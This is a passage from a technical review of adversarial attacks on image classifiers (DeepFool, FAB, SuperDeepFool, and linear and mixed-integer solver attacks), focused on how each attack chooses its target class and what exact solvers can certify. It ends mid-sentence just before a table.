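Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with two earlier attacks. The L-BFGS method of Szegedy's group solves a series of optimization problems for each image, while the fast gradient sign method takes a single step based on the sign of the loss gradient. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbation as a fraction of the size of the image, and the time per image. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small color photographs in ten classes.

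| Network and data | DeepFool | L-BFGS method | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (20 ms) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) | 0.39 (10 ms) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (180 ms) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) | 0.13 (50 ms) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | | 0.035 (50 ms) |
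| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | | 0.047 (80 ms) |

DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than the L-BFGS method in a small fraction of the time, but comparing the whole algorithms can't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of target. The L-BFGS method looks for the smallest change that produces one specified label, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not state which label they specified. If it was often a poor choice, that could explain some of DeepFool's advantage on LeNet (0.20 against 0.25). To isolate the effect of the target, they would have had to run DeepFool again with the target fixed.

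The ImageNet running times are also a little odd. The published algorithm loops over every wrong class, so a single step should take a thousand gradients. Yet DeepFool took only about ten times as long as the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient. Either the experiments considered only some of the classes, or the software computed many gradients together very efficiently.

### Keeping only the highest-scoring candidates

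Published implementations of DeepFool limit the classes it considers. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, and *deepfool.py*, a PyTorch version on GitHub, both default to ten classes: the current top class and the nine rivals with the highest scores. The limit changes nothing for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have only nine wrong classes. For ImageNet, it reduces the gradients computed per step from a thousand to ten and leaves out 990 of the 999 wrong classes.

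Both programs use the score only to make the shortlist, then choose the target from it by the ratio. CleverHans ranks the classes again at every step, so a class that starts in twentieth place can join the shortlist if its score rises. *deepfool.py* ranks them only once, on the original image, so a class left off the shortlist can't join it later.

A shortlist misses the nearest class when that class's score is too low. In the four-class linear example, a limit of two rivals would keep only A and C, and the attack would find a distance of 0.783 instead of 0.50. The rule for safely skipping classes in the linear case is little help in a network, because it relies on $n_{\max}$, and finding $n_{\max}$ there requires the gradients of all the classes, which the shortlist was meant to avoid computing.

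It is less clear how often the limit matters on real networks. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* says that DeepFool usually swaps the top two classes. If so, the nearest class would seldom lie outside the top ten, but the paper gives no frequency. And if the DeepFool runs behind this remark used a shortlist, they can't show how often the nearest class lies outside it.

Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, list the number of classes among DeepFool's parameters but don't give the default. They ask researchers to report every parameter value they use. This is good advice for DeepFool on ImageNet, because two people who use different limits on the number of classes are running different attacks.

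### Returning to the original image

Two later attacks keep DeepFool's rule for choosing the target and change what happens after the choice.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, comes from Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. At each step it chooses the class with the smallest ratio, just as DeepFool does. It then finds the nearest point on that class's linearized boundary twice, once from the current image and once from the original. Writing $P$ for this projection, the next image is roughly

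$$x_{i+1} = (1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,P(x_0),$$

where $\alpha$ is at most 0.1 in the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The second term pulls the attack back toward the original image. FAB also makes its steps slightly too long, by 5% on those datasets, to get across the boundary sooner. And it doesn't stop at the first success. It records the perturbed image, moves a tenth of the way back to the original, and continues, choosing the target afresh each time.

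In the two-pixel example, FAB makes the same detour toward A. Its first successful perturbation is (0.945, 1.26), with a length of 1.575. The next two have lengths of 1.451 and 1.380, approaching the minimum of 1.2 as the leftover change to the first pixel shrinks.

SuperDeepFool makes a simpler correction. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, then computes the gradient difference between the new class and the original class there. It keeps only the part of the perturbation along this direction. If the label has gone back to the original, it runs DeepFool again from the resulting point. In the example, one projection turns (1, 1.2) into (0, 1.2), which is the minimum perturbation.

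The correction is worthwhile because the shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, and DeepFool's perturbations are often far from perpendicular. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary, which would be 1 for a perfect attack. DeepFool averaged 0.89 on a small LeNet but only 0.14 on a ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees. SuperDeepFool averaged 0.72 on the ResNet-18. DeepFool also overshot the boundary. On CIFAR-10, many of its perturbations still changed the label after being shrunk by almost 10%.

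On a standard CIFAR-10 network, SuperDeepFool reduced the median L2 perturbation from DeepFool's 0.26 to 0.09, while the average number of gradients rose only from 14 to 25. FAB reached 0.11. On an ImageNet network, the medians were 0.31 for DeepFool, 0.10 for FAB and 0.09 for SuperDeepFool. All three attacks choose their targets by the ratio, so the fact that DeepFool's perturbations are about three times as long as SuperDeepFool's is mostly a sign that DeepFool handles its target badly after choosing it, and only weak evidence against the ratio rule.

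Croce and Hein got a similar result when they added FAB's parts to DeepFool one at a time, on an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The pull toward the original image strengthened the attack without the backward move, and also with it when the number of random restarts was the same.

FAB can choose a poor target because the ratio it uses to select a class doesn't account for the limits on pixel values, although its projections do. In the four-class linear example, suppose the second pixel can't rise by more than 0.2. FAB chooses B, whose ratio is 0.50, and pushes the second pixel to its limit. At that point, B's ratio is 0.30 and C's is 0.69, so FAB chooses B again and cannot move until it restarts from a different point, even though a run aimed at C would succeed. With hundreds of pixels, such a clear-cut case is unlikely, but the same mismatch can still lead FAB to choose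 a class that requires changes outside the limits.

### The price of choosing at every step

Choosing the target by the ratio requires a gradient for every class, and FAB computes these gradients at every step. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. On CIFAR-10, they recorded about 360 forward passes and 1,620 backward passes for one version of FAB, which is consistent with 180 steps of two forward passes and nine backward passes, one for each wrong class. An attack that needs only one pass in each direction per step can run 1,000 steps within the same limit. On ImageNet, with 999 wrong classes, FAB would reach the limit before completing a second step.

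Memory is also a problem, because FAB stores a gradient for every class. That takes 7,840 numbers for an MNIST digit and about 150 million for an ImageNet photograph of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels in three colors.

For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein therefore added a version that fixes the target for a whole run. It computes only the gradient of the difference between two scores, so the amount of computation per step does not depend on the number of classes. The first run targets the runner-up, and each restart targets the class with the next highest score. Any wrong label counts as a success, even if it is not the target.

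This version goes back to ordering classes by score instead of by the ratio. Even so, when Croce and Hein used it with the top ten classes in AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, it was almost always stronger than the original FAB on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though almost always weaker on MNIST.

CIFAR-10 is the most informative of these cases because it has only ten classes, so the top ten include every alternative. There the fixed-target version is exhaustive, and it beat choosing the nearest linearized boundary at every step. On ImageNet it won despite ignoring about 990 classes, so the separate runs more than made up for any harm from the shortlist. The comparison can't show how large that harm was, because the two versions differ both in which classes they consider and in whether they keep the same target. The MNIST result shows that committing to each class in turn is not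 always better in practice, even though exhaustive targeting would be unbeatable if every run found the minimum for its class.

### How the attacks rank

The 2024 benchmark of Cinà and colleagues scores each attack from 0 to 100 on each model. A score of 100 means that for every image the attack found a perturbation as small as the smallest found by any attack in the benchmark. In L2, DDN and APGD had the highest average score over five CIFAR-10 models, 92.9. DDN adjusts the size of the perturbation separately from its direction, and APGD is a fixed-budget attack that adapts its own step size. Two versions of DeepFool averaged 40.6 and 32.3, among the five worst results. In L-infinity, DeepFool averaged 46.8. The highest average there was 97.6, for a form of APGD that attacks several target classes and keeps the best result, but ordinary APGD was only 0.1 points lower.

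FAB's scores need a closer look, because one model accounts for most of its losses. These are the L2 results for one version each of FAB and DeepFool:

| CIFAR-10 model | Best attack | FAB | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 98.9 | 96.9 | 67.2 |
| Certified defense | 88.7 | 86.1 | 57.6 |
| Adversarial training | 98.0 | 97.4 | 27.1 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 98.4 | 95.6 | 50.0 |
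| Gradient obfuscation | 95.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

On the first four models, FAB stays within 3 points of the best attack and averages 94, while DeepFool averages about 50. As in the smaller comparisons, the attacks share a rule for choosing targets, but the results depend heavily on what each attack does after choosing one.

DeepFool and FAB both perform poorly on the last model. They changed the label on more than 90% of the images, but with perturbations far larger than necessary. The model's defense keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a small change to the image can switch some signals on and others off and make the scores jump. The gradient at one point then does not reliably predict the scores nearby. This probably affects DeepFool and FAB more than other attacks because they use the gradient to calculate how far to move as well as to choose the target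 class.

Croce and Hein had presented FAB as resistant to defenses that hide useful gradients, and it does resist those that rescale the scores. If a network multiplies all its scores by a million, the usual training loss becomes so flat that its gradient rounds to zero. The ratio does not change, because the gap and the gradient difference grow by the same factor. On one CIFAR-10 network with badly scaled scores, a standard attack based on that loss left a robust accuracy of 90.2%, and FAB left 0.3%. The ratio is still unreliable when scores jump from one point to the next.

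## Two solver-based attacks: the second-highest label, and every label in turn

DeepFool and FAB choose a target by dividing score gaps by gradient differences, then compute the step with a formula. An attacker can instead give the linear approximation to an optimization solver, which handles the limits on pixel values and the scores of all the other classes at once. The attacker still has to choose a target before running the solver. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, target only the runner-up. Lucas Beerens and Desmond Higham, in *Adversarial Ink*, target every wrong class in turn and keep the smallest perturbation.

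### A linear program for one label

Bastani and colleagues wanted to know the L-infinity distance from an image $x_0$ to the nearest mislabeled one. Their method depends on ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network's scores are linear functions of the pixels. The images that leave every unit in the state it has at $x_0$ make up the linear region of $x_0$, written $Z(x_0)$. In this region each unit's input must keep its sign, which gives one linear inequality per unit, so the region is convex.

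Within the region, the closest image with label $t$ is the solution of a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

$$\text{minimize } \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon & \text{for every pixel } i,\\ x \in Z(x_0), & \\ g_t(x) \ge g_j(x) & \text{for all } j \ne t. \end{cases}$$

The last line holds the K-1 dominance constraints, which require label $t$ to score higher than every other label. The program is large because every ReLU unit contributes constraints, but most of them don't affect the answer. Bastani and colleagues therefore solve with the equations alone, add whichever inequalities the solution violates, and solve again, repeating until it violates none. This gives the same answer as the full program and takes about 1.5 seconds per MNIST image instead of more than two minutes.

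Their exact definition of robustness takes the minimum over all wrong labels. In the experiments, they solve the program only for the runner-up label, "for efficiency" according to their overview and "for simplicity" according to the detailed description.

### Why the estimate can only be too large

The program looks for the closest point in a set, and both shortcuts make that set smaller. Staying in one linear region leaves out mislabeled images elsewhere, and fixing the label leaves out images in the same region with other wrong labels. The closest point of a smaller set can't be closer than the closest point of the whole set. Write $D_b(t)$ again for the smallest perturbation that makes $t$ win, $D_b^Z(t)$ for the smallest one that stays in the region, and $s$ for the runner-up. Then

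$$\min_{t \ne y} D_b(t) \;\le\; \min_{t \ne y} D_b^Z(t) \;\le\; D_b^Z(s),$$

where the left side is the true distance and the right side is what Bastani and colleagues compute.

A one-pixel example shows both errors. Suppose that after a change of $r$, in either direction, two rival classes trail the original by

$$\Delta_A = 1 - r - 5\max(0,\, r - 0.4), \qquad \Delta_B = 1.2 + 2r.$$

A is the runner-up. The single ReLU unit is off at the start and switches on at $r = 0.4$, so the linear region is $r \le 0.4$. In this region, A's score never gets closer than 0.6 to the original class's score, so the program for A has no solution. The estimated distance is then infinite by definition, and the image counts as robust at any budget. Trying every label would also solve for B, which gives $r = -0.6$ and a finite estimate of 0.6. This is still larger than the true minimum of 0.5, where A catches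 up shortly after the unit switches on.

The K-1 output constraints can increase the overestimate, and Bastani and colleagues didn't need them to measure the distance to any wrong label. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes the convention for such measurements, in which a target only guides the search and any misclassification found on the way counts. Under that convention, the pairwise constraint between $s$ and $y$ is enough.

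### What the experiments measured

Bastani and colleagues report two statistics, both with a threshold of 20 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Adversarial frequency is the share of images whose distance is at most 20. Adversarial severity is the average distance among those images, so a lower number is worse.

Overestimated distances can only lower the frequency. They can raise or lower the severity, because a weaker attack misses some images that a better one would include, and these may lie close to the threshold. If an attack finds distances of 10 and 25 for two images, and only the first is within the threshold, the severity is 10. If a better attack lowers the 25 to 18, which is within the threshold, the severity rises to 14, and the network looks more robust even though it hasn't changed.

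On MNIST they attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network, and compared the linear program with the L-BFGS method of Szegedy's group. They also retrained the network on adversarial examples from each attack, for two rounds, and measured the frequency again:

| Network | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
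| Retrained on linear-program examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

The linear program found more than five times as many vulnerable images in the original network as L-BFGS did, in about the same time. The fast gradient sign method found one in 10,000. The linear program was the stronger attack but gave the milder severity, 12.4 compared with 11.9 for L-BFGS, where a higher number is milder.

On CIFAR-10, a 23-layer network that classified 91.31% of test images correctly had a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82. Each image took 10 to 15 seconds. One round of retraining lowered the frequency only to 59.6% and raised the severity to 3.88.

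Bastani and colleagues used the runner-up label as the target for both the linear program and L-BFGS. This makes the comparison of the two optimizers fair, so the gap between 1.32% and 7.15% is not due to the choice of target. They report no runs with any other label. The true frequencies are therefore at least 7.15% and 61.5%, but the paper does not show how much higher the measured values would have been with all nine labels.

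Attacking only the runner-up to save time is reasonable for the larger jobs. If the other labels each take as long as the runner-up, trying every label increases the time for the 10,000 MNIST test images from about 4 hours to 38, and for the CIFAR-10 test set from a day or two to between 10 and 16 days. But checking the shortcut on 100 MNIST digits would have taken less than half an hour.

The retraining results have a related weakness. Bastani and colleagues warn that a network can overfit to the attack that supplied its training examples, and the second row of the table supports this. The retrained network looks better by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but hardly changes when measured with the linear program. A network could also overfit to the choice of target. Bastani and colleagues retrained their own network on runner-up examples and then tested it with runner-up attacks. Some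 of the fall from 7.15% to 5.03% could therefore come from images where the runner-up is now farther away and another class is the nearest, which only an attack on the other classes would show.

NIPS 2016 accepted the paper and published six reviews of it. Two reviewers objected to the single linear region, one because smaller perturbations might lie outside it and the other because a network may be nearly linear well beyond the region where it is exactly linear. None of the six mentioned the single target label. One noticed that the formula for fixing the ReLU units has its two cases switched. As printed, it sets the active units to zero, which looks like a misprint, since the paper defines a ReLU layer correctly earlier.

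### More regions and more labels

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, lifted both restrictions. Their attack measures distance in L2, so the problem in each region is a quadratic program. They solve one program per wrong class, each with only the pairwise constraint, and keep the smallest perturbation. Then they pick random points near the best perturbations so far and repeat this in the regions around those points, for up to 1,531 regions per image.

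They tested this on two small MNIST networks, one with 50 hidden units and one with 65, where an exact solver could find the true minimum perturbation. With all nine targets, the attack matched the exact solver on all 50 test images. DeepFool's perturbations were on average 12% and 14% longer than the minimum on the two networks, and about 60% longer in the worst cases. The attack averaged at most about 2 seconds per image, compared with over 1,000 for the exact solver.

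Croce and Hein say that the image's own region contains the best adversarial example only "in some cases", which supports the two reviewers. They don't report how often this happens, or how well the attack would have done if it had targeted only the runner-up label, so it's unclear how much of the perfect score came from searching extra regions and how much from trying extra labels.

For networks with five or ten hidden layers, they went back to one target per image, the class that DeepFool had reached. On traffic signs, with normally trained networks, their attack beat Carlini and Wagner's on 91.0% of images with one hidden layer, 79.7% with five and 76.6% with ten. On CIFAR-10, the shares were 98.3%, 96.0% and 86.4%. The single target may partly explain the decline, but deeper networks also have far more regions to search, and the number of targets and the depth changed at the same time.

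A faster version targets only the highest-scoring wrong classes. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) run one search for each of the top five wrong classes on MNIST, the top three on CIFAR-10 and the top 15 on a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. For each class, they take the nearest training image that the network assigns to that class, move it toward the original until just before its label changes, and start the search there.

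On an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity attacks, this left a robust accuracy of 25.8% at an L2 budget of 1.5, compared with 74.8% for a standard gradient attack with 10,000 random restarts. Croce and colleagues note that they did not try all nine classes, so the true figure could be lower still. The obvious reason for the shortlist is time. Attacking 500 CIFAR-10 images from three starting classes took 150 hours on one graphics processor, and nine classes would take about 450 hours at that rate.

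### Every class, with a new linear model at each step

Beerens and Higham start from backward error, an idea that *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis* (Beuzeville, Boudier and colleagues, 2021) took from numerical analysis. The backward error of a computed result is the size of the smallest change to the input that would make the result exactly right. For a classifier, the attacker picks a wrong output and looks for the smallest change to the image that produces it.

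Let $J$ be the Jacobian at the current image, whose rows are the gradients of the class scores. In the linear approximation, the shortest perturbation that changes the scores from $g$ to a chosen list $\hat g$ is $J^{\dagger}(\hat g - g)$, where $J^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse. Sridhar's multi-class formula also uses the pseudoinverse, but it fixes the final scores in advance. Here the solver chooses $\hat g$ from all the lists in which the target has the highest score. The dominance constraints remain inequalities, so a class that is far behind can stay far behind.

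The iterative version works directly with the perturbation. If $r$ is the perturbation so far, each step solves a constrained least-squares problem for a further change $\delta$:

$$\text{minimize } \|r + \delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} \hat g = g(x_0 + r) + J\delta, & \\ \hat g_t \ge \hat g_j & \text{for all } j \ne t,\\ 0 \le x_0 + r + \delta \le 1. & \end{cases}$$

The attack then adds only a tenth of $\delta$ to $r$, recomputes the Jacobian and solves again. Because this problem minimizes the length of the whole perturbation, rather than the length of each step as DeepFool does, a later step can undo unnecessary movement from an earlier one.

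Beerens and Higham found that about 30 steps were enough. On a linear classifier, each step would cover a tenth of the remaining distance to the solution, so 30 steps would cover about 96% of the original distance. They then search for the smallest multiple of $r$ that gives the target label on the real network. This search is necessary because, unlike Bastani and colleagues, they don't confine the solver to the region where the linear model is exact. Most of their experiments use a network with smooth tanh units, which has no such regions.

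With ten classes, their untargeted attack takes nine runs of 30 steps:

| Attack on a ten-class network | Target classes | Linear models per target | Problems per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beerens and Higham | 9 | 30 | 270 |
| Croce and Hein, small networks | 9 | up to 1,531 | up to 13,779 |

Croce and Hein solve fewer problems than the maximum in the table, because quick checks rule some out. Beerens and Higham's attack solves 270 problems per image because it tries each of the nine other classes and solves 30 problems for each, renewing the linear model every time. For a network with a thousand classes, it would need to solve 29,970 problems per image.

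They also ran the attack without access to gradients, estimating each Jacobian by changing one pixel at a time, and got essentially the same results. Doing this for every class takes over 200,000 queries for a single digit.

In their untargeted comparison on MNIST, the attack found slightly smaller L2 perturbations than DeepFool and a standard gradient attack. They attribute this to letting the solver choose the final scores and to updating the linear model. But DeepFool also updates its linear model, and trying every label as the target could also explain the result. They don't report a run that targeted only the runner-up, which would have helped separate these explanations.

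### The best target for a 9

Beerens and Higham's count of the easiest targets for 1,000 images covers several versions of the attack. One version may change any pixel. Another also minimizes the L2 norm but can't touch pixels that are blank in the original, so that the result looks like uneven ink instead of a smudged background. These are the best targets for images of a 9, leaving out classes with 2% or less in both columns:

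| Best target for a 9 | Any pixel may change | Blank pixels stay blank |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42% | 24% |
| 4 | 23% | 63% |
| 8 | 15% | 8% |
| 3 | 9% | 2% |
| 5 | 9% | 2% |

Beerens and Higham's explanation is that some people write a 4 with an open top, which resembles a 9 without the upper part of its loop. The attack can remove that part by fading existing ink. Another version of the attack, which also leaves blank pixels unchanged but minimizes the largest relative change to any pixel, favored the 4 as well, in 59% of cases. So for the 9, the favored label seems to depend more on which pixels the attacker may change than on the norm.

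A rule based only on the network's scores for the original image, such as "take the runner-up", gives the same target for both attacks, because those scores don't depend on the attack. The 4 was the best target for 63% of the 9s in one column and 23% in the other, so if both attacks used the same images, the best target changed for at least 40% of them. For each of those images, such a rule gives the wrong target for at least one of the two attacks.

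A fixed target for each digit does no better. Always targeting the class that wins most often for a given digit would pick the right class 49% of the time when any pixel may change and 41% when blank pixels must stay blank, with all ten digits weighted equally.

The effect of a wrong choice is harder to judge because the tables count winners without reporting how much longer the perturbation toward the next-best class was. Many of the misses could be near-ties. The tables also omit the winning class's score rank, so they can't show how often the runner-up was the best target for either attack.

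An attacker who ranks classes by DeepFool's ratio could at least adapt it to the task by leaving the blank pixels out of the norm of each gradient difference. The score gap can't be adapted this way because it has no term that depends on which pixels may change.

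## Exact solvers: what one target can and cannot prove

The linear programs of Bastani and colleagues describe a network exactly only within one linear region, while a mixed-integer program describes the whole network. If the solver finishes, it returns either the optimum under the attacker's condition or a proof that no allowed perturbation meets that condition. Most of the programs below impose the condition for only one wrong class, so the attacker still has to choose a target, and the proof covers only that class.

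### One switch for each undecided unit

A ReLU unit turns its input $a$ into the output $h = \max(0, a)$. Before the main solve, the attacker computes bounds $l \le a \le u$ that hold for every allowed image. A unit with $u \le 0$ always outputs 0, and a unit with $l \ge 0$ always passes its input on, so both kinds are linear. Any other unit is undecided, and Tjeng and colleagues give it a switch $s$:

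$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge a, \quad h \le u s, \quad h \le a - l(1-s), \quad s \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The encoding is exact. If the switch is on ($s = 1$), the inequalities $h \ge a$ and $h \le a$ force the output to equal the input. If it is off, $h \ge 0$ and $h \le 0$ force the output to be zero, and $h \ge a$ then rules out positive inputs.

Solvers handle the switches with branch and bound. They first let every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program whose optimum cannot exceed the true smallest perturbation. Then they pick a switch with a fractional value, set it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and solve both. They drop any branch whose bound is no smaller than the smallest perturbation found so far.

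With $n$ undecided units, a solver may have to rule out $2^n$ settings. One of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested has 400 ReLU units, of which 55 were undecided on average. That allows about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ settings, yet the solver explored an average of only 87 branches. Another network had 298 undecided units out of 500. The solver took more than five minutes per image on that network and hit its 20-minute limit on 16% of the images.

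The bounds strongly affect how much branching a solver needs. Suppose a unit's input is 0, so its true output is also 0. With bounds of -1 and 1 and the switch halfway on, the relaxed program allows any output up to 0.5. With bounds of -10 and 10, it allows any output up to 5, and later layers can magnify the error. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate bounds $l$ and $u$ with a single symmetric bound, the average time per image on one network rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

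A more recent paper, *FormuEvo*, describes a system in which language models rewrite optimization programs so that solvers finish sooner. On a network task, the rewritten program solved 86 of 100 problems within ten minutes, compared with 71 for the "standard" program, which the paper attributes to Tjeng and colleagues. But that standard program uses one symmetric bound per unit, while the rewritten one uses separate lower and upper bounds. Tjeng and colleagues already used separate bounds in 2017, so at least part of the improvement probably comes from a weak baseline.

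### Which target, and which question

The published programs differ in their targets, in the condition they impose and in what the solver optimizes:

| Target | Condition or objective | What the optimum gives |
|---|---|---|
| The digit (d + 5) mod 10 | Smallest L1 change that puts the target 20% above every other output | Distance to one preset label, with a margin |
| A random wrong label | Largest lead over the original class within a budget | Whether that label can overtake |
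| The second-likeliest label | Smallest L1 change that lifts the target level with the original class | Distance at which the runner-up overtakes |
| The highest-scoring wrong label | Largest lead over the original class within an L1 budget | Whether the runner-up can overtake |
| A specified wrong label | Smallest L1 change that lifts the target level with the original class | Distance at which that label overtakes |
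| Any wrong label | At least one wrong class beats the original | Whether the image is robust, or its true distance |

The first rule comes from Matteo Fischetti and Jason Jo, in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*. It pairs 4 with 9, which look alike, but it also requires a 1 to become a 6. Fischetti and Jo added the 20% margin to show how easily a solver handles extra requirements, and it does that well. As a measure of robustness, their optimum is too large, because another digit may be nearer and a digit can win by less than 20%. The output units in the printed model are ReLUs, so the condition also holds if all ten output zero, even though no digit has won.

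The networks were tiny, and the times given here are for one target. On a network with 24 hidden units, the solver took 0.6 seconds per image. With 70 units, it finished only 67% of the images within five minutes, even after a separate round of bound tightening. On some networks with 100 to 200 units, it took an hour or more.

Calvin Tsay and colleagues use two of the rules in *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks*. They pick random labels when they maximize the target's lead within a budget, and the second-likeliest label when they minimize the perturbation. They find the minimization considerably harder because nothing limits the image in advance. On a network with two layers of 50 units, their best encoding solved 93 of these minimization problems within an hour, and the standard encoding solved 52. With two layers of 100 units, the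 numbers fell to 13 and 7. Testing one label per image is a fair way to compare encodings, which was their aim.

*PySCIPOpt-ML* also targets the runner-up label and limits the total change to a 16-by-16 image. The printed objective minimizes the runner-up's output minus the original label's, which would increase the original label's lead. The sign is evidently an error, because the paper describes the task as maximizing the chance of misclassification. Its solver could handle networks with up to six hidden layers of 16 units within half an hour.

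*FormuEvo* uses a specified target label but does not explain how to choose it. Its larger test networks have 20 classes, so each solve covers one of 19 possible mistakes.

### Success for one class, failure for one class

An image is vulnerable if some wrong class can overtake the original class with some allowed perturbation. It is robust if no wrong class can do so with any allowed perturbation. In symbols, with $y$ as the original class and $R$ as the set of allowed perturbations,

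$$\text{vulnerable: } \exists k \ne y\; \exists r \in R:\; g_k(x_0 + r) \ge g_y(x_0 + r),$$

$$\text{robust: } \forall k \ne y\; \forall r \in R:\; g_k(x_0 + r) < g_y(x_0 + r).$$

A successful attack on any one class settles the first statement. An exact solver that finds no solution for class $t$ has checked every perturbation in $R$, but only for $k = t$. In the earlier example of a 9 that is closer to a 7 than to a 4, the solver can prove that the budget is too small to reach the 4, even though it is large enough to reach the 7.

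Exactness can make this mistake more tempting. Most people know that a better attack might succeed where a gradient attack failed, but when a solver reports that a problem has no solution, they may forget that the problem concerned only one label. The "verification" experiments of Tsay and colleagues maximize the lead of a single label and stop once the solver determines whether that lead can be positive. A positive lead shows that the image is vulnerable, but proving that the lead can't be positive rules out only that label and leaves the other eight incorrect labels unchecked.

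The same asymmetry applies to distances. Suppose the solver runs out of time on each class $k$, having found a perturbation of size $U_k$ and proved that none smaller than $L_k$ exists for that class. The true distance $D_c$ to any wrong label then satisfies

$$\min_{k \ne y} L_k \;\le\; D_c \;\le\; \min_{k \ne y} U_k.$$

Any single $U_k$ is a valid upper bound, but the lower bound requires all K-1 classes, because an omitted class may be the nearest. One unfinished solve can therefore prevent a certificate. If each of nine solves had a 95% chance of finishing in time, independently of the others, all nine would finish for only 63% of the images.

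A certificate also needs either the pairwise or the dominance constraints for each class. The 20% margin isn't enough, because even if the solver proved that none of the nine digits can win by 20%, one of them might still win by 10%.

### One program for every alternative

Instead of solving K-1 programs, an attacker can put the choice of class into the program. Give each wrong class $k$ a switch $c_k$ and require

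$$g_y(x) - g_k(x) \le M_k(1 - c_k) \;\text{ for all } k \ne y, \qquad \sum_{k \ne y} c_k = 1, \qquad c_k \in \{0,1\},$$

where $M_k$ is at least as large as the biggest lead that $y$ can have over $k$ on any allowed image. Exactly one switch is on. For that class, the right side is 0 and the inequality becomes the pairwise constraint. For the others, the right side is $M_k$ and the inequality excludes nothing. Every solution is therefore an image on which some wrong class has caught up with $y$. Conversely, given any such image, switching on a class that has caught up satisfies all the constraints. The program covers exactly the untargeted condition, at the price of K-1 extra switches.

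Tjeng and colleagues get there by encoding the highest wrong score, $m$, as a variable of its own:

$$m \ge g_k, \qquad m \le g_k + (1 - c_k)(u_{\max,-k} - l_k), \qquad \sum_{k \ne y} c_k = 1.$$

Here $l_k$ is a lower bound on class $k$'s score, and $u_{\max,-k}$ is the largest upper bound among the other wrong classes. A further constraint is $g_y < m$. In this version the switch must mark the highest-scoring wrong class, whereas in the shorter version it may mark any class that beats $y$. Both versions give the same smallest perturbation. The paper also allows an intermediate case in which the attacker accepts any label from a chosen set.

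*PySCIPOpt-ML* already contains a similar encoding for classifiers. Each class has a binary variable and a slack variable that measures how far the class's score is below the highest score. If a class's binary variable is 1, its slack must be 0. Setting the original class's binary variable to 0 would therefore turn the runner-up attack into an untargeted one.

In the worst case, a single program covering all $K-1$ alternative classes has as many cases to check as $K-1$ separate programs. With $n$ undecided units, each separate program has $2^n$ settings of the units, for a total of $(K-1)2^n$. The combined program has the same total because it has $2^n$ settings for each of the $K-1$ choices of class.

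The relaxation can make the combined program slower. In the four-class linear example, A, C and B trail $y$ by 1, 1.75 and 2. If each pixel can change by at most 1 in either direction, the largest possible leads of $y$ over these classes are $M_A = 2$, $M_C = 4.75$ and $M_B = 6$. If the solver sets each switch to one third, the right sides of the constraints become 1.33, 3.17 and 4. All three exceed the gaps at the original image, so the unperturbed image satisfies the relaxed program, which gives a lower bound of zero.

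The solver then has to branch. If it minimizes the L1 norm and branches on B first, it solves five linear programs: the relaxed program, the program for B, another useless relaxation with A and C half on, and the programs for A and C. Trying the classes separately takes three. Both methods find a minimum norm of 0.5, for B.

For a network, the combined program has an offsetting advantage. Once the solver finds a perturbation of size 0.5 for one class, it can drop any branch for another class whose lower bound reaches 0.5. Separate programs can do the same if the best distance so far is passed to each as a limit, and they can also run on different machines. With either method, which class is tried first affects the running time but not the final answer.

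### Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's results

In 2017, this encoding gave the first exact robust accuracy for an MNIST classifier with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images, counting those the network already got wrong, and proved the network robust on all the others. Before that, the error rate was known only to within a range. Projected gradient descent, a standard fixed-budget attack, succeeded on 4.11% of the images, and the best certificates could not prove robustness for 5.82%.

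On a network trained for a budget of 0.4, the gradient attack found errors on 39.22% of 10,000 images and the exact solver on 48.98%, a difference of 976 images. Tjeng's group attributes such misses to the attack's starting points and does not examine its target classes. Their solver also ran on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLU units and timed out on only 0.31% of the images.

Much of this speed came from removing possibilities before the main solve, among the wrong labels as well as the ReLU units. These are averages per image for the five MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1:

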